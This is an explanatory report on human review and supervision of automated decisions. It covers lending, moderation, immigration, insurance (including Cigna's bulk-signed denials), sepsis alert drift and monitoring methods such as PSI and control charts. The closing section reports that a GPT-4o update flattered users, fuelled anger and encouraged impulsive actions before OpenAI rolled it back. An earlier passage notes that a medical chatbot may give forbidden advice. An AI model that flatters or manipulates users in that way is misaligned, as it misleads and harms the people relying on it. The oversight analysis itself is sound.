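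The lender can find out which of these situations it is in by asking underwriters to record why they override the model, and whether they know something that isn't in the file or just read the same facts differently. If overrides based on a different reading do worse than the model, the lender should stop allowing them. This comparison is difficult because applicants whom the underwriter turns down never get the chance to repay, so the lender would learn very little about those refusals and mostly about loans that underwriters approved when the model would have rejected them.

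## AI that prepares a case for a policy reviewer's decision

The lender's compliance reviewer works from a written policy, whereas an underwriter adds most when they know something that isn't in the file. For compliance reviews, the lender can therefore use decision preparation, in which the software assembles the case and then waits for the reviewer to decide. Whether the wait is worthwhile depends mostly on how many of the software's mistakes the reviewer finds.

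### From application to record

Suppose the lender's policy requires two years of tax returns from self-employed applicants and limits debt payments to 40% of income. A freelance designer who was an employee until last year applies with only one return from freelancing. The case then goes through seven stages.

1. **Intake.** The software records the application, identifies the designer as self-employed and selects the version of the policy in force that day.
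2. **Gathering of evidence.** It collects the tax return, bank statements and a credit report, and asks the designer for the second return.
3. **Matching to the rule.** It checks each condition separately. Debt payments are 31% of income, which is within the limit, but one return is missing.
4. **Proposed outcome.** It proposes a refusal under the clause on tax returns.
5. **The file.** The compliance reviewer sees the proposal, the clause and the evidence together.
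6. **The decision.** The reviewer can approve, refuse, return the case for more evidence or escalate it. Here they escalate, because the policy doesn't cover people who have just become self-employed.
7. **The record.** The lender stores the proposal, the decision, the reason and the evidence as it stood at the time.

If the reviewer could only approve or refuse, they would have to either break the policy or turn down a sound applicant for lacking a document that doesn't exist. When the reviewer escalates the case instead, whoever maintains the policy also learns that it has a gap.

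The same stages occur in other fields:

| Field | Written rule | What the software prepares | What the reviewer decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content moderation | The platform's content policy | The post, its context and the clauses it may break | Whether to remove the post |
| Money-laundering alerts | The bank's criteria for suspicious activity | The transactions, the customer's history and the reason for the alert | Whether to close the alert or report the customer |
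| Health-insurance approval | The insurer's coverage policy | The request, the medical records and the coverage criteria | Whether the insurer will pay |

In content moderation, a keyword filter can only find forbidden words, but a language model with the platform's rules in its prompt can find violations that contain none. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) gives the example of speculative answers on a history forum. The model can also pick out the clauses that apply to a post, so the moderator doesn't have to search the rulebook for them.

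*It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) objects that a model relies on past language and its context, while communities keep changing how they use words. For example, a group may have adopted an old insult as a friendly greeting. This is a good reason to give moderators the posts whose meaning depends on current usage. This shift in usage matters less for the lender's policy, because the meaning of "two years of tax returns" changes little from year to year.

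### What the reviewer needs to see

A file that lets the reviewer check the proposal, and not just read it, has four parts:

- **The rule**, in its exact wording. A paraphrase may drop the exception that decides the case.
- **The facts that meet or fail it**, each with a link to the document it came from.
- **Missing facts**, including what the software looked for and where.
- **Conflicts between rules**, with both clauses shown. For example, the lender may calculate income from the last 12 months but also forbid staff to count parental leave against an applicant.

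Gaps in the facts are the easiest thing to leave out of a case summary. A summary that gives an applicant's income as $3,000 a month looks the same whether or not the software searched for a second job. The reviewer may also miss a conflict between two policy clauses if the software applies one and never mentions the other.

The approval controls matter as well as the contents of the case. The University of Kent's *Is a Human in the Loop Enough?* describes a hypothetical system that sorts students' requests for support, drafts a reply and gives staff three options: approve, edit or refer. If approving takes one click and rejecting takes several steps or a written justification, staff with a long queue have a reason to approve. The lender could ask for a one-line reason whether the reviewer approves or rejects.

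A more detailed case file takes longer to review. In *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026), five reviewers checked AI-generated video ads. On the same 60 ads, the median review took 4.1 minutes with an AI's findings on screen and 2.9 minutes without them. At $20 an hour, that is about $1.40 and $1.00 per review. The findings also made reviewers more consistent with one another. One reviewer marked far fewer scenes as faulty than a colleague when the findings were hidden, but came close to the others' rate when they were visible (59% against 64%). This doesn't show that the reviews became more accurate, because reviewers could turn an AI finding into their own mark with a thumbs up.

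Opening the file with the proposed outcome raises the same question as showing an expert the AI's answer first. A written rule allows a compromise in which the reviewer marks each condition as met or not met, with the evidence in view, before the software reveals its proposal. Any disagreement is then about a particular condition, which makes it easier to settle than a general difference of opinion.

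### Where to place the decision point

The software should stop before the first step that is hard to undo. At the lender, it can ask for a missing document, but it should stop before paying out a loan. Refusing a loan is also hard to undo if it makes the applicant lose a house purchase. Time can also make a step irreversible. If a platform deletes a post advertising an event that evening, restoring it the next day is useless.

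Building the stop for human approval into the software is safer than relying on an instruction. According to TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions*, the IT services company Cognizant has designed certain AI agents so that a person must sign off any transaction they initiate.

Many organisations need human review only before refusals. Canada's immigration department, IRCC, does this for applications to extend a visit. According to IRCC's *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications*, software approves the eligibility of the most routine applicants and sends everyone else to an officer. In every case, an officer also does the security and criminal checks, makes the final decision and can overturn the software's finding on eligibility. IRCC's 2025 briefing note *AI AND AUTOMATION FOR IMMIGRATION DECISIONS* states that none of the department's AI-enabled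 tools can make or recommend a refusal.

One reason to treat the two outcomes differently is that a wrong refusal usually hurts the applicant, who may not know how to challenge it, while a wrong approval mostly costs the organisation, which has chosen to take that risk. Some laws also allow only a qualified person to refuse an application. If the lender's model proposes 600 approvals and 400 refusals a day, reviewing only the refusals cuts the number of cases to review by 60%.

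For money-laundering alerts, the same reasoning leads to the opposite conclusion. Wrongly reporting a customer may harm them, but nobody complains when a bank wrongly closes an alert, so that mistake can stay hidden for years. A bank that let software close alerts by itself would need another way to find such mistakes.

Software that can approve applications but not refuse them can still influence who gets refused. Once it has approved the routine cases, officers know that the remaining applicants didn't qualify as routine, and they may read those files more suspiciously. IRCC says that officers still approve most of them. New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa* reports that people who are refused or face long delays often have no way to know whether automated sorting affected their case.

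US health insurers have made a similar promise about prior authorisation, in which an insurer decides before treatment whether it will pay. *Prior Authorization Industry Initiative* (2026), from the trade associations AHIP and BCBSA, sets out their members' commitment that a licensed and qualified clinician will review every denial based on medical necessity. The heading describes AI as limited to approvals, but the commitment itself would still let software propose a denial for a clinician to sign, which IRCC rules out.

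The insurers also promise to answer at least 80% of approvals in real time by 2027. AJMC (2026) notes that this means 80% of approvals of complete electronic requests, not 80% of all requests. The National Health Law Program's *Voluntary Industry Prior Authorization Commitments* objects that the target rewards speed over careful individual review. That objection is weaker for approvals that software can safely make alone, but stronger if the pressure for speed spreads to the clinicians who handle the remaining requests.

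### When review is worth its cost

Reviewing a proposal pays if the loss it prevents is greater than the cost of the review plus the cost of wrong overrides:

Error rate × share caught × loss per error > cost per review + (share of proposals that are right × share of those overturned × loss per wrong override)

Suppose 2% of the software's proposals are wrong, reviewers catch 60% of these, and each error would cost $2,000. Review then prevents an average loss of $24 per case. If a review costs $8 and reviewers wrongly overturn 1% of correct proposals at a loss of $500 each, the total cost is $12.90 per case ($8 plus $4.90). The table shows how easily the result can change.

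| Situation | Benefit per case | Cost per case | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful review | $24.00 | $12.90 | +$11.10 |
| Reviewers catch only 20% of errors | $8.00 | $12.90 | −$4.90 |
| The software's error rate falls to 1% | $12.00 | $12.95 | −$0.95 |
| Reviewers catch 20%, but a review costs only $2 | $8.00 | $6.90 | +$1.10 |

If haste cuts the share of errors caught to 20%, review costs more than it saves. At these costs, reviewers have to catch about 32% of errors to break even. The last row accounts for the lower cost of a hurried review. Review is then still barely worth its cost, so a manager who checks only whether it is worth having could conclude that everything is fine even though nine-tenths of its value has been lost.

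In this example, careful review reduces the number of mistakes per 1,000 cases only from 20 to about 18, because reviewers catch 12 wrong proposals but add about 10 new mistakes. Review is still worth its cost because the errors it removes cost four times as much as the ones it adds. If the two cost the same, the lender would spend $8 a case to avoid about two mistakes per 1,000 cases.

The formula averages over all cases, but software can often estimate how likely each proposal is to be right. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a rule for this. Let *q* be the chance that the proposal is right, *r* the chance that a case is still wrong after review, *c* the cost of a review and *L* the loss from an error. Accepting the proposal has an expected loss of (1 − *q*) × *L*, and reviewing it has an expected loss of *c* + *r* × *L*. Review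 is therefore better when:

*q* < 1 − *r* − *c*/*L*

When *c* is $8, *r* is 0.8% and an error would cost $2,000, the lender should review any proposal with less than a 98.8% chance of being right. If an error would cost only $100, the threshold drops to 91.2%. With a single confidence threshold for every kind of case, reviewers will therefore waste time on some cases and miss others that need attention. The rule depends on the software's confidence being accurate and on the assumption that a mistake the reviewer adds costs as much as one the software made.

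People often guess how accurate reviewers are. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) simulated reviewers of differing accuracy, using a model for environmental data that passed its harder cases to a person. The model's own answers were right on about 93% of the cases it passed on, so a reviewer had to do better than that to raise overall accuracy. A reviewer who was right 95% of the time raised it from 92.7% to 93.6%, while one who was right 90% of the time lowered it to 91.3%.

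Flagging an error helps only if staff then correct it. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated reviews of payments in SNAP, the US food-benefit programme, and counted how many jurisdictions could reach an error target. When staff reviewed AI-flagged cases and also did ordinary reviews of the rest, 27 jurisdictions reached the target if staff corrected every real error the AI flagged, and 24 did if they corrected 60%. Failed corrections did more damage than missed flags in this set-up because cases without a flag could still get an ordinary review, but staff did not review flagged cases again.

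The formula also doesn't specify whose losses count. If a lender wrongly refuses an applicant, it loses the profit on one loan, while the applicant may lose a home. Reviewing refusals can easily look too expensive to a company that counts only its own losses.

### A doctor at the decision point

Researchers at Google have tested AI that prepares cases for doctors to decide, even though written rules don't settle most of those cases. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes g-AMIE, a version of the company's medical chatbot that interviews patients but must not give them individual medical advice.

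The chatbot takes the patient's history by text, lists possible diagnoses and asks questions to narrow them down. A second AI agent checks each reply and rewrites any that contain medical advice, because a chatbot trained to be helpful may give it when a patient worried about cancer asks. After the interview, the system writes a note containing the patient's account, any measurements, an assessment and a plan, along with a draft message to the patient. A doctor sees the note and draft beside the full transcript, can edit both, and then either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

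In the trial, actors played patients in 60 scenarios. Each scenario ran three times, once with g-AMIE as the interviewer, once with an early-career doctor, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. Like g-AMIE, the human interviewers had to withhold advice. Twenty experienced doctors then reviewed the cases without knowing who had done the interviews.

g-AMIE's leading diagnosis was correct in 81.7% of cases, compared with 53.3% for the early-career doctors and 63.3% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Reviewing a g-AMIE case took a doctor about 40% less time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study. The reviewing doctors accepted g-AMIE's message, with or without edits, in 56 of the 60 scenarios.

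Independent raters judged that the doctors' edits improved g-AMIE's diagnoses in 4 scenarios and worsened them in 13. Edits to cases that early-career doctors had prepared improved the diagnoses in 12 scenarios. Some of this difference could be statistical, since good work has less room to improve. But it also fits the earlier finding that people add little to a strong AI unless they have information it lacks.

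The reviewing doctors could read the transcript but couldn't ask the patient a quick question. This made it hard for them to find out what was missing, which is much of what an expert does best. In interviews, they asked for more ways to make contact or escalate. Without a written rule, there was also no agreed standard for a good edit. The raters judged that doctors had failed to edit the message appropriately in 43.3% of g-AMIE's cases, even though the doctors often gave clinical reasons for their changes.

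Diagnosis scores may understate what the doctors contributed, since the doctors consistently corrected invented or misremembered details and often added tests or more urgent care. They had no training for the task, and all the authors worked for Google's parent company, which funded the study. Still, the result is a reason not to treat an expert as a policy reviewer. A doctor making a decision needs a quick and easy way to get new information, and possibly a narrower task, such as checking for danger signs, instead of a general invitation to improve the text.

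The AI can stop for review more often, but this takes more of the reviewers' time. Vedadi and colleagues describe Mo, a medical chatbot from the French company Alan. A doctor must rate each of Mo's replies within 15 minutes, so the service can only handle as many conversations as the available doctors can review. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) tested AMIE with real patients in a primary care clinic while people supervised the conversations live. The supervisors never had to stop a conversation for safety reasons, and AMIE's diagnoses and plans were similar in overall quality to those of the clinic's doctors. Because the supervision was live, the study doesn't show whether a doctor who reads the case later would catch a mistake.

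### Refusals signed in bulk

At the US health insurer Cigna, doctors had to sign refusals before they took effect, so the decision point was in the right place. But in 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that signing could involve little review. Cigna's PxDx system compared each claim with a list of the tests and procedures that the company accepted for each diagnosis. Claims that didn't match went to a company doctor for refusal. According to former employees, the doctors signed these refusals in batches without opening the patients' files, and one said that signing 50 took ten seconds.

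Internal documents showed that Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each. That is about 100 hours of work, compared with 25,000 hours if they had spent five minutes on each claim. One doctor refused 121,000 claims in those two months. The company sent doctors a monthly scorecard of how quickly they cleared PxDx cases.

Nobody opened the files because doing so would have cost too much. Former executives said that an ordinary refusal could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay small claims without question. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list, and estimated that the change would lead to 17,800 refusals a year and save about $2.4 million. That is roughly $135 a claim, so ordinary review by doctors would have cancelled the saving. Cigna also estimated that only 5%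 of people would appeal a PxDx refusal, which would leave patients to bear the cost of most mistakes.

Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, was one patient who did appeal. Cigna had refused to pay the $350 bill for a blood test that confirmed he had a vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency, although he would have needed a test to show one. An independent reviewer overturned the refusal seven months after the test.

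Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created PxDx to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and that the system did not let doctors reject claims without examining them. It also said the reviews took place after treatment, so they did not deny anyone care. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built PxDx, said that the system identified claims Cigna had a right to deny, and that patients could appeal.

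Even if the list was mostly right, doctors who signed without opening the files would have caught almost none of its mistakes. Their review added cost, and its only benefit was the appearance of a medical decision. The rule was also unsuited to the method, because whether a test is medically necessary depends on the patient, and a table of diagnoses and procedures can only approximate that.

Cigna has signed the insurers' newer commitment to have clinicians review denials. But the commitment sets no minimum standard for those reviews, and it covers prior authorisation, whereas PxDx dealt with claims after treatment.

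### Accuracy under volume

PxDx is an extreme case of a limit that applies to every review queue. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) states it as *V* × *L* ≤ *C*, where *V* is the number of cases, *L* here is the time a proper review takes, and *C* is the reviewers' available time. If the lender has 400 proposed refusals a day and each needs eight minutes, it needs about 53 hours of review a day. Nine people who can each review well for six hours provide 54 hours, which is just enough. If refusals rise to 600 with the same team, each case gets 5.4 minutes, and reviewers will leave something in the file unread.

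When reviewers miss more errors, the software can appear to improve. Suppose it makes errors in 2% of 1,000 cases. Reviewers who catch 60% of those 20 errors report 12 and miss 8. If they become rushed and catch only 20%, they report 4 and miss 16, and a manager who sees only the reported errors would think the software had got better. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls the general condition oversight saturation and warns that it can go unnoticed long before a serious failure.

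People report checking less when they are busy. Interviewees in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) adjusted their effort to the stakes, the time available and their confidence in the AI. Some deliberately skipped checks on work that mattered little, which is sensible, but others didn't notice at the time that their attention had slipped. The study relies on self-reports, so it can't measure how many more errors they missed.

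Those errors may come from not checking the source documents. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a language model reviewed financial figures that another AI had drafted. It corrected the wrong figure all 20 times it looked up a line that exposed one, and it missed errors when it didn't look up the relevant line. If people behave the same way, though they may not, reviewers' time is better spent opening source documents than rereading the summary.

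Even an unhurried reviewer makes mistakes. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content* (2026) compared a language model with human reviewers on posts that policy specialists had already labelled. The model's accuracy was within about 3% of the reviewers', and the majority verdict of three reviewers differed measurably from a single reviewer's. An organisation that tests its software against single reviewers' decisions will therefore count some of the reviewers' mistakes as the software's. A smaller set of cases on which several specialists have agreed is a better standard.

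The same set can also test the reviewers. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recommends planting known errors in the queue, counting how many the reviewers catch, and comparing their override rate with the software's known error rate. If the lender's software is wrong in 20 cases per 1,000 and reviewers override it in only 2, they catch at most 10% of its errors, however much review time they log.

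### Officials who follow advice selectively

Even with enough time, some reviewers follow the advice when it agrees with what they already think, rather than judging it on its merits. This pattern is called selective adherence. Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen tested for it with 124 Dutch police officers in *‘Just like I thought’*. The officers read about a burglary, a cash-machine robbery and a stabbing, and chose between two places to help close off the area. A mock AI system recommended one of the places, sometimes in line with the officer's professional intuition and sometimes against it.

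Officers trusted the recommendation more, and were inclined to follow it, when it matched their intuition. Explaining the recommendation made no difference. This reliance on intuition is reassuring when the AI is wrong and the officer is right, but it also means the AI is unlikely to correct an officer who is wrong or prejudiced. In an earlier experiment that Selten and colleagues discuss, algorithmic advice likewise failed to override decision makers' stereotypes.

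In a larger study of discrimination, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either a fair AI or a biased one. The professionals followed the advice in 55% of cases whichever AI it came from. They rejected nearly half of the recommendations, but they didn't reject the biased AI's more often. Improving the AI did more good. The European Commission (2025), whose research centre ran the study, reports that the fair AI reduced gender bias in the decisions but didn't eliminate it.

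Individual judges differ greatly in how they use algorithmic advice. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of algorithms in court, describes a trial in which judges followed a risk score's recommendations 70% of the time, and other studies in which they often overrode the algorithm. One study found that a subset of judges did better than the algorithm, but some departures from the advice may also reflect racial bias. The average override rate can't distinguish a judge who improves on the algorithm from one who makes its results less fair.

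A policy reviewer's overrides are easier to examine than a judge's, because the reviewer can name which clause and which fact the software got wrong. The lender can then compare similar cases. If reviewers accept payslips in place of a missing tax return for some applicants but refuse them for others in the same position, either the policy is unclear or the reviewers are applying it unequally. To find out which, the lender also needs a record of the cases where reviewers agreed with the software, because selective adherence affects those too.

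## AI that runs under a system owner's supervision

In supervised operation, nobody reads the lender's routine applications, so a mistake will probably go uncorrected unless the applicant complains. Supervision therefore suits work where the lender can tolerate some errors, as long as the owner quickly notices when they become more common.

Many organisations do not re-evaluate AI tools after deploying them. According to *From Algorithm to Bedside* (2026), a guide to AI for clinicians, most clinical AI tools now in use are not systematically re-evaluated.

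### Four kinds of drift

Drift can start in several places, and the owner needs different evidence to find each kind.

- **Changed inputs.** The data reaching the model no longer resemble the data it learned from. du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, describe a model that treats anyone with more than two recent credit enquiries as high risk. If a new lender enters the market and checks the whole population for marketing purposes, everyone gains an enquiry and looks riskier, though nobody has become less likely to repay.
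- **A changed link between inputs and right answers.** The same file now calls for a different decision. Suppose a town's largest employer announces that it will close in six months. Applicants from the town report the same incomes and debts as before, but more of them will default.
- **Changed model behaviour after an update.** In March 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, lowered the default amount of reasoning in its coding agent, Claude Code. Users soon reported that it seemed less intelligent, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*.
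- **A changed policy that the system still applies in its old form.** The lender lowers its limit on debt payments from 40% to 35% of income on 1 July, but nobody updates the software, which goes on passing applicants at 38%. It works exactly as it did in June, and it is now wrong.

A policy change is the easiest of these to prepare for because the lender knows the date. It can keep a list of the systems that apply each clause and run a made-up application at 38% through each one on the morning of 1 July.

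The town with the closing factory is a much harder case. Charts of applicants' incomes and debts will stay flat for months, until people begin to miss payments. *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* warns against taking unchanged distributions as proof that nothing has shifted. It also suggests that different kinds of shift usually occur together, so an owner who finds one cause shouldn't assume it is the only one.

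### Why case reviewers miss drift

Suppose the model's error rate doubles from 2% to 4%. Someone who checks 20 randomly chosen cases a day and recognises every error can expect to find 0.4 errors a day before the rise and 0.8 after it. They will find no errors on 67% of days before the rise and on 44% of days after it.

The number of cases needed to detect such a change against a known baseline is roughly:

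*n* = (1.96 × √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.84 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)))² ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₀)²

Here *p*₀ is the old error rate and *p*₁ the new one. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% in a two-sided test, which can detect a fall as well as a rise. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the change if it is real. Detecting a rise from 2% to 4% takes about 480 cases, or 24 working days at 20 cases a day. By then a model that handles 1,000 applications a day will have made about 480 extra errors.

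Less favourable assumptions push the number up quickly.

| Situation | Cases to check |
|---|---|
| Errors rise from 2% to 4% | About 480 |
| The same rise, but the checker recognises only 60% of errors | About 810 |
| The same rise, but the lender must also measure the old rate | About 1,140 before and 1,140 after |
| Errors rise from 2% to 2.4% | About 10,000 |

Reviewers rarely see a random sample of cases. A compliance reviewer who reads only proposed refusals never sees a loan that the model wrongly approved, and an underwriter who gets only the difficult files can't tell whether the model is handling the easy ones correctly.

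Serious drift can look small to someone who sees only individual cases. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* took a model trained on intensive-care patients from 2008–2010 to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and applied it to patients from 2017–2019. Per 100 patients, of whom 11 would develop sepsis, the model missed one more case and raised seven more false alarms than it had on patients from 2008–2010. A doctor who sees a handful of these patients a week would struggle to notice the change.

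Ten people who each check 20 random cases a day will cover 480 cases in less than three days, so the reviewers may already have the evidence between them if somebody combines their results.

### Comparing inputs with a stability index

An owner can also look for changed inputs without judging any case. Banks commonly use the population stability index, or PSI, which compares the share of applicants in each band of some characteristic with the shares when the model was built:

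PSI = sum over all bands of (new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share)

Suppose the share of applicants with low incomes has fallen from 50% to 35%, the share with middle incomes has stayed at 30%, and the share with high incomes has risen from 20% to 35%.

| Income band | Old share | New share | Difference | ln(new ÷ old) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.50 | 0.35 | −0.15 | −0.357 | 0.0535 |
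| Middle | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| High | 0.20 | 0.35 | +0.15 | +0.560 | 0.0839 |
| **PSI** | | | | | **0.137** |

The difference and the logarithm always have the same sign, so a fall in one band can't cancel a rise in another.

By convention, the owner takes no action if the PSI is below 0.10, looks for the cause if it is between 0.10 and 0.25, and may need to rebuild the model if it is higher. The lender's PSI of 0.137 would call for an investigation. In *The Population Resemblance Statistic*, Potgieter, van Zyl and colleagues (2023) trace these thresholds to an example that Lewis published in 1994 and call them arbitrary.

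Their main complaint is that the thresholds do not depend on the number of applicants. If nothing has changed, a three-band PSI will still exceed about 0.12 one time in 20 with 50 applicants. With 1,000 applicants, the level exceeded that often is only 0.006. A reading of 0.137 is therefore weak evidence of change with 50 applicants but overwhelming evidence with 1,000. When Potgieter and colleagues simulated 50 applicants in ten bands with no real change, the index passed 0.25 in 24% of cases, and a reading above that level may call for a rebuild.

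They also found that with 500 applicants, the index almost never reached 0.25 when the true shift was 0.10. This seems to me a smaller fault than the false alarms, since a shift of 0.10 is too small to call for a rebuild under the customary scale.

An ordinary significance test has the opposite weakness. Du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of 100,000 customers whose share of men moves from 50% to 50.5%. A standard test rejects the hypothesis of no change (*p* = 0.15%), but few lenders would care about so small a shift. As a measure that is easier to explain, du Pisanie and colleagues suggest the overlap between the two distributions, which is the sum of the smaller share in each band. For the lender's income bands, it is 85% (35 + 30 + 20).

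The index can also miss a problem confined to a small group. Suppose the late freelance earnings raise the share of all applicants with recorded incomes below the policy's minimum from 20% to 23%. With two bands, below and above the minimum, the PSI is about 0.005, which looks stable. But if 100 of the 1,000 daily applications come from freelancers, and the number of those below the minimum has risen from 20 to 50, the PSI for freelancers alone is 0.42. The owner therefore needs to calculate the PSI separately for groups whose data come from different sources.

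Checking each characteristic separately also matters because, as du Pisanie and colleagues point out, one change may raise applicants' predicted risk while another lowers it, leaving the average unchanged. Measures of inputs cannot detect a change in policy, and on their own they cannot detect a change in how the inputs relate to the right answers.

### Control charts, audits and late outcomes

The owner can plot outputs on a control chart, which has a centre line at the usual value and a limit on either side, typically three standard deviations away. A point outside the limits is a reason to investigate. At the lender's usual 600 approvals a day, the limits are about 554 and 646. Chance alone will put a day outside them roughly once a year.

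The late freelance earnings reduce approvals to about 570, which is inside the limits, so a daily chart would take about a week on average to raise an alarm. A cumulative chart detects small, lasting changes sooner. Each day the owner takes the shortfall below 600, subtracts an allowance of 15, and adds the result to a running total that can't go below zero. The allowance normally keeps the total close to zero. With 30 approvals missing every day, the total grows by about 15 a day and passes an alarm level of 40 after three or four days. False alarms would be about as rare as false low readings on the daily chart.

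Approvals vary more in practice than in this arithmetic. People may apply for different loans at weekends, for example, so the owner should compare Mondays with other Mondays.

The lender can use random audits to check whether approvals were right, which the owner can't tell from a chart of approvals. In an audit, a person rechecks a sample of all decisions, including routine ones. The auditor should work from the current policy, not the software's summary of it, or the audit will miss any policy change that the software missed. The right sample size, and when sampling can replace full review, depend on what the lender learned in a trial period.

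An audit still compares the model with a person's opinion. The actual outcome of a loan is known much later, because lenders often define default as three missed payments in 12 months. If the model predicts a 5% risk for each of 100 customers, the lender can check after a year whether about five defaulted. Nine defaults would be fairly weak evidence of a problem, because the number varies by chance with a standard deviation of about two. Missed first payments give the owner an earlier but less reliable indication.

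Outcomes can also mislead when people act on the predictions. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) examines this problem in hospitals, where doctors treat patients to prevent the predicted event. Suppose a model flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would become seriously ill without treatment, and doctors prevent 20 of those illnesses. The records then show only 20 illnesses, so the model looks half as accurate as it was. Retraining it on those records could make it underestimate the risk to such patients if they go untreated.

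### Sepsis alerts in hospitals

Sepsis models are a good test of this kind of monitoring because hospitals have used them for years and researchers have tracked the results. Epic Systems, a maker of health-record software, released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* cites an independent validation in which the model detected only 33% of sepsis cases and 12% of its alerts were correct.

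COVID-19 then changed the mix of patients in hospital. The University of Michigan paused the sepsis model's alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses said there were too many. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, later counted the alerts at Michigan and three other health systems. Between the third week before the first case and the fourth week of the outbreak, the share of patients with an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. The number of alerts rose by 43%, even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients.

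Their weekly figures are enough to draw a control chart. In the eight weeks before the first case, the share averaged 9.0%, with a standard deviation of 0.4 points, so the upper limit is about 10.3%. The share passed that limit in the second week of the outbreak (10.6%) and reached 15.2% in the third. A chart of the number of alerts would have stayed just inside its limit until the fourth week, because falling patient numbers hid part of the rise. Eight weeks of pooled data make a rough baseline, but the two-week difference comes entirely from whether the owner plots the share or the number of alerts.

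The nurses noticed this drift without a chart because the alerts were adding to their workload. They didn't have to work out whether any particular alert was wrong. The study didn't measure accuracy either. Hospitals had cancelled routine operations and the remaining patients were sicker, so many of the additional alerts may have been justified. Michigan still had a reason to pause the alerts if staff couldn't respond to so many.

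Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can adjust to their own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. It did better than the original at every site. But the score at which it caught 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory, on a scale from 0 to 100. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold, it would have missed many more cases. Staff would also have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that followed within 12 hours.

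Even a single hospital can get very different results from the same model, depending on how it counts predictions. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) scored the second version of a sepsis model on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The model scored 0.86 when they counted only each patient's highest prediction and 0.62 when they counted every prediction. Alerts were right 14.5% of the time by the first method and 4% by the second. A system owner whose dashboard shows only the per-patient figures may not understand why nurses are complaining.

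A better version also helps only the hospitals that install it. More than 100 organisations still used the original in August 2025, according to Epic.

### What the owner can do about drift

The owner's options run from looking more closely to switching the system off.

| Action | When it fits | At the lender | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigate | A measure has moved and nobody knows why | Check the data feeds and compare groups of applicants | Errors continue in the meantime |
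| Narrow the scope | The errors fall in a group that the lender can identify | Stop the model from deciding freelancers' applications | Someone else must decide those cases |
| Add review | The errors are spread out, but people can recognise them | Have staff check refusals before they take effect | Staff time, and reviewers will miss some errors |
| Roll back | The errors began with an update | Restore last month's version | The lender loses the update's improvements |
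| Stop | The harm is serious and nothing milder will contain it | Send every application to staff | Delays and a backlog |

An owner needn't go through the actions in order. If the model starts paying out loans to people who never applied, the lender should stop it first and investigate afterwards. The right action also depends on the kind of drift. Rolling back to last month's version fixes a bad update, but it won't help when income data arrives late or a town is about to lose its main employer.

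Software can sometimes limit which cases it handles. *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes a sepsis model that marks a patient as "indeterminate" instead of giving a risk score if the data look unfamiliar. This should limit the damage from changed inputs, but it won't help when patients whose data look familiar begin to have different outcomes.

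An overseer may be able to fix the problem without changing the model. Gaube and colleagues include changes to the task, the staff and the organisation among the interventions an overseer can make. The lender could ask freelancers to upload their own invoices until the supplier fixes the problem.

It helps to decide in advance what will trigger each action, since a manager under pressure to keep loans moving can always find a reason to wait another week. *AEGIS* (2026), a proposed system for governing medical AI that changes after launch, does this in a test on sepsis data. Each new version of the model is tested on the same 4,067 held-out cases. The system rejects a version that catches less than 65% of sepsis cases and sends one that catches at least 65% but less than 66% to clinicians for review. A separate drift score triggers an alarm at 0.90. The one-point gap leaves clinicians little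 to decide, but because the thresholds are set in advance, anyone can dispute them before a bad version arrives.

Stopping an AI system requires another way to do its work. When Michigan paused its alerts, doctors and nurses could still look for sepsis themselves. If the lender stopped its model and staff needed eight minutes for each of 1,000 daily applications, it would need about 133 hours of staff time a day. If a lender doesn't have enough staff, the system owner will be very reluctant to stop the model, despite having the authority to do so.

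### Good metrics and uneasy testers at OpenAI

In April 2025, OpenAI rolled back an update that had made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

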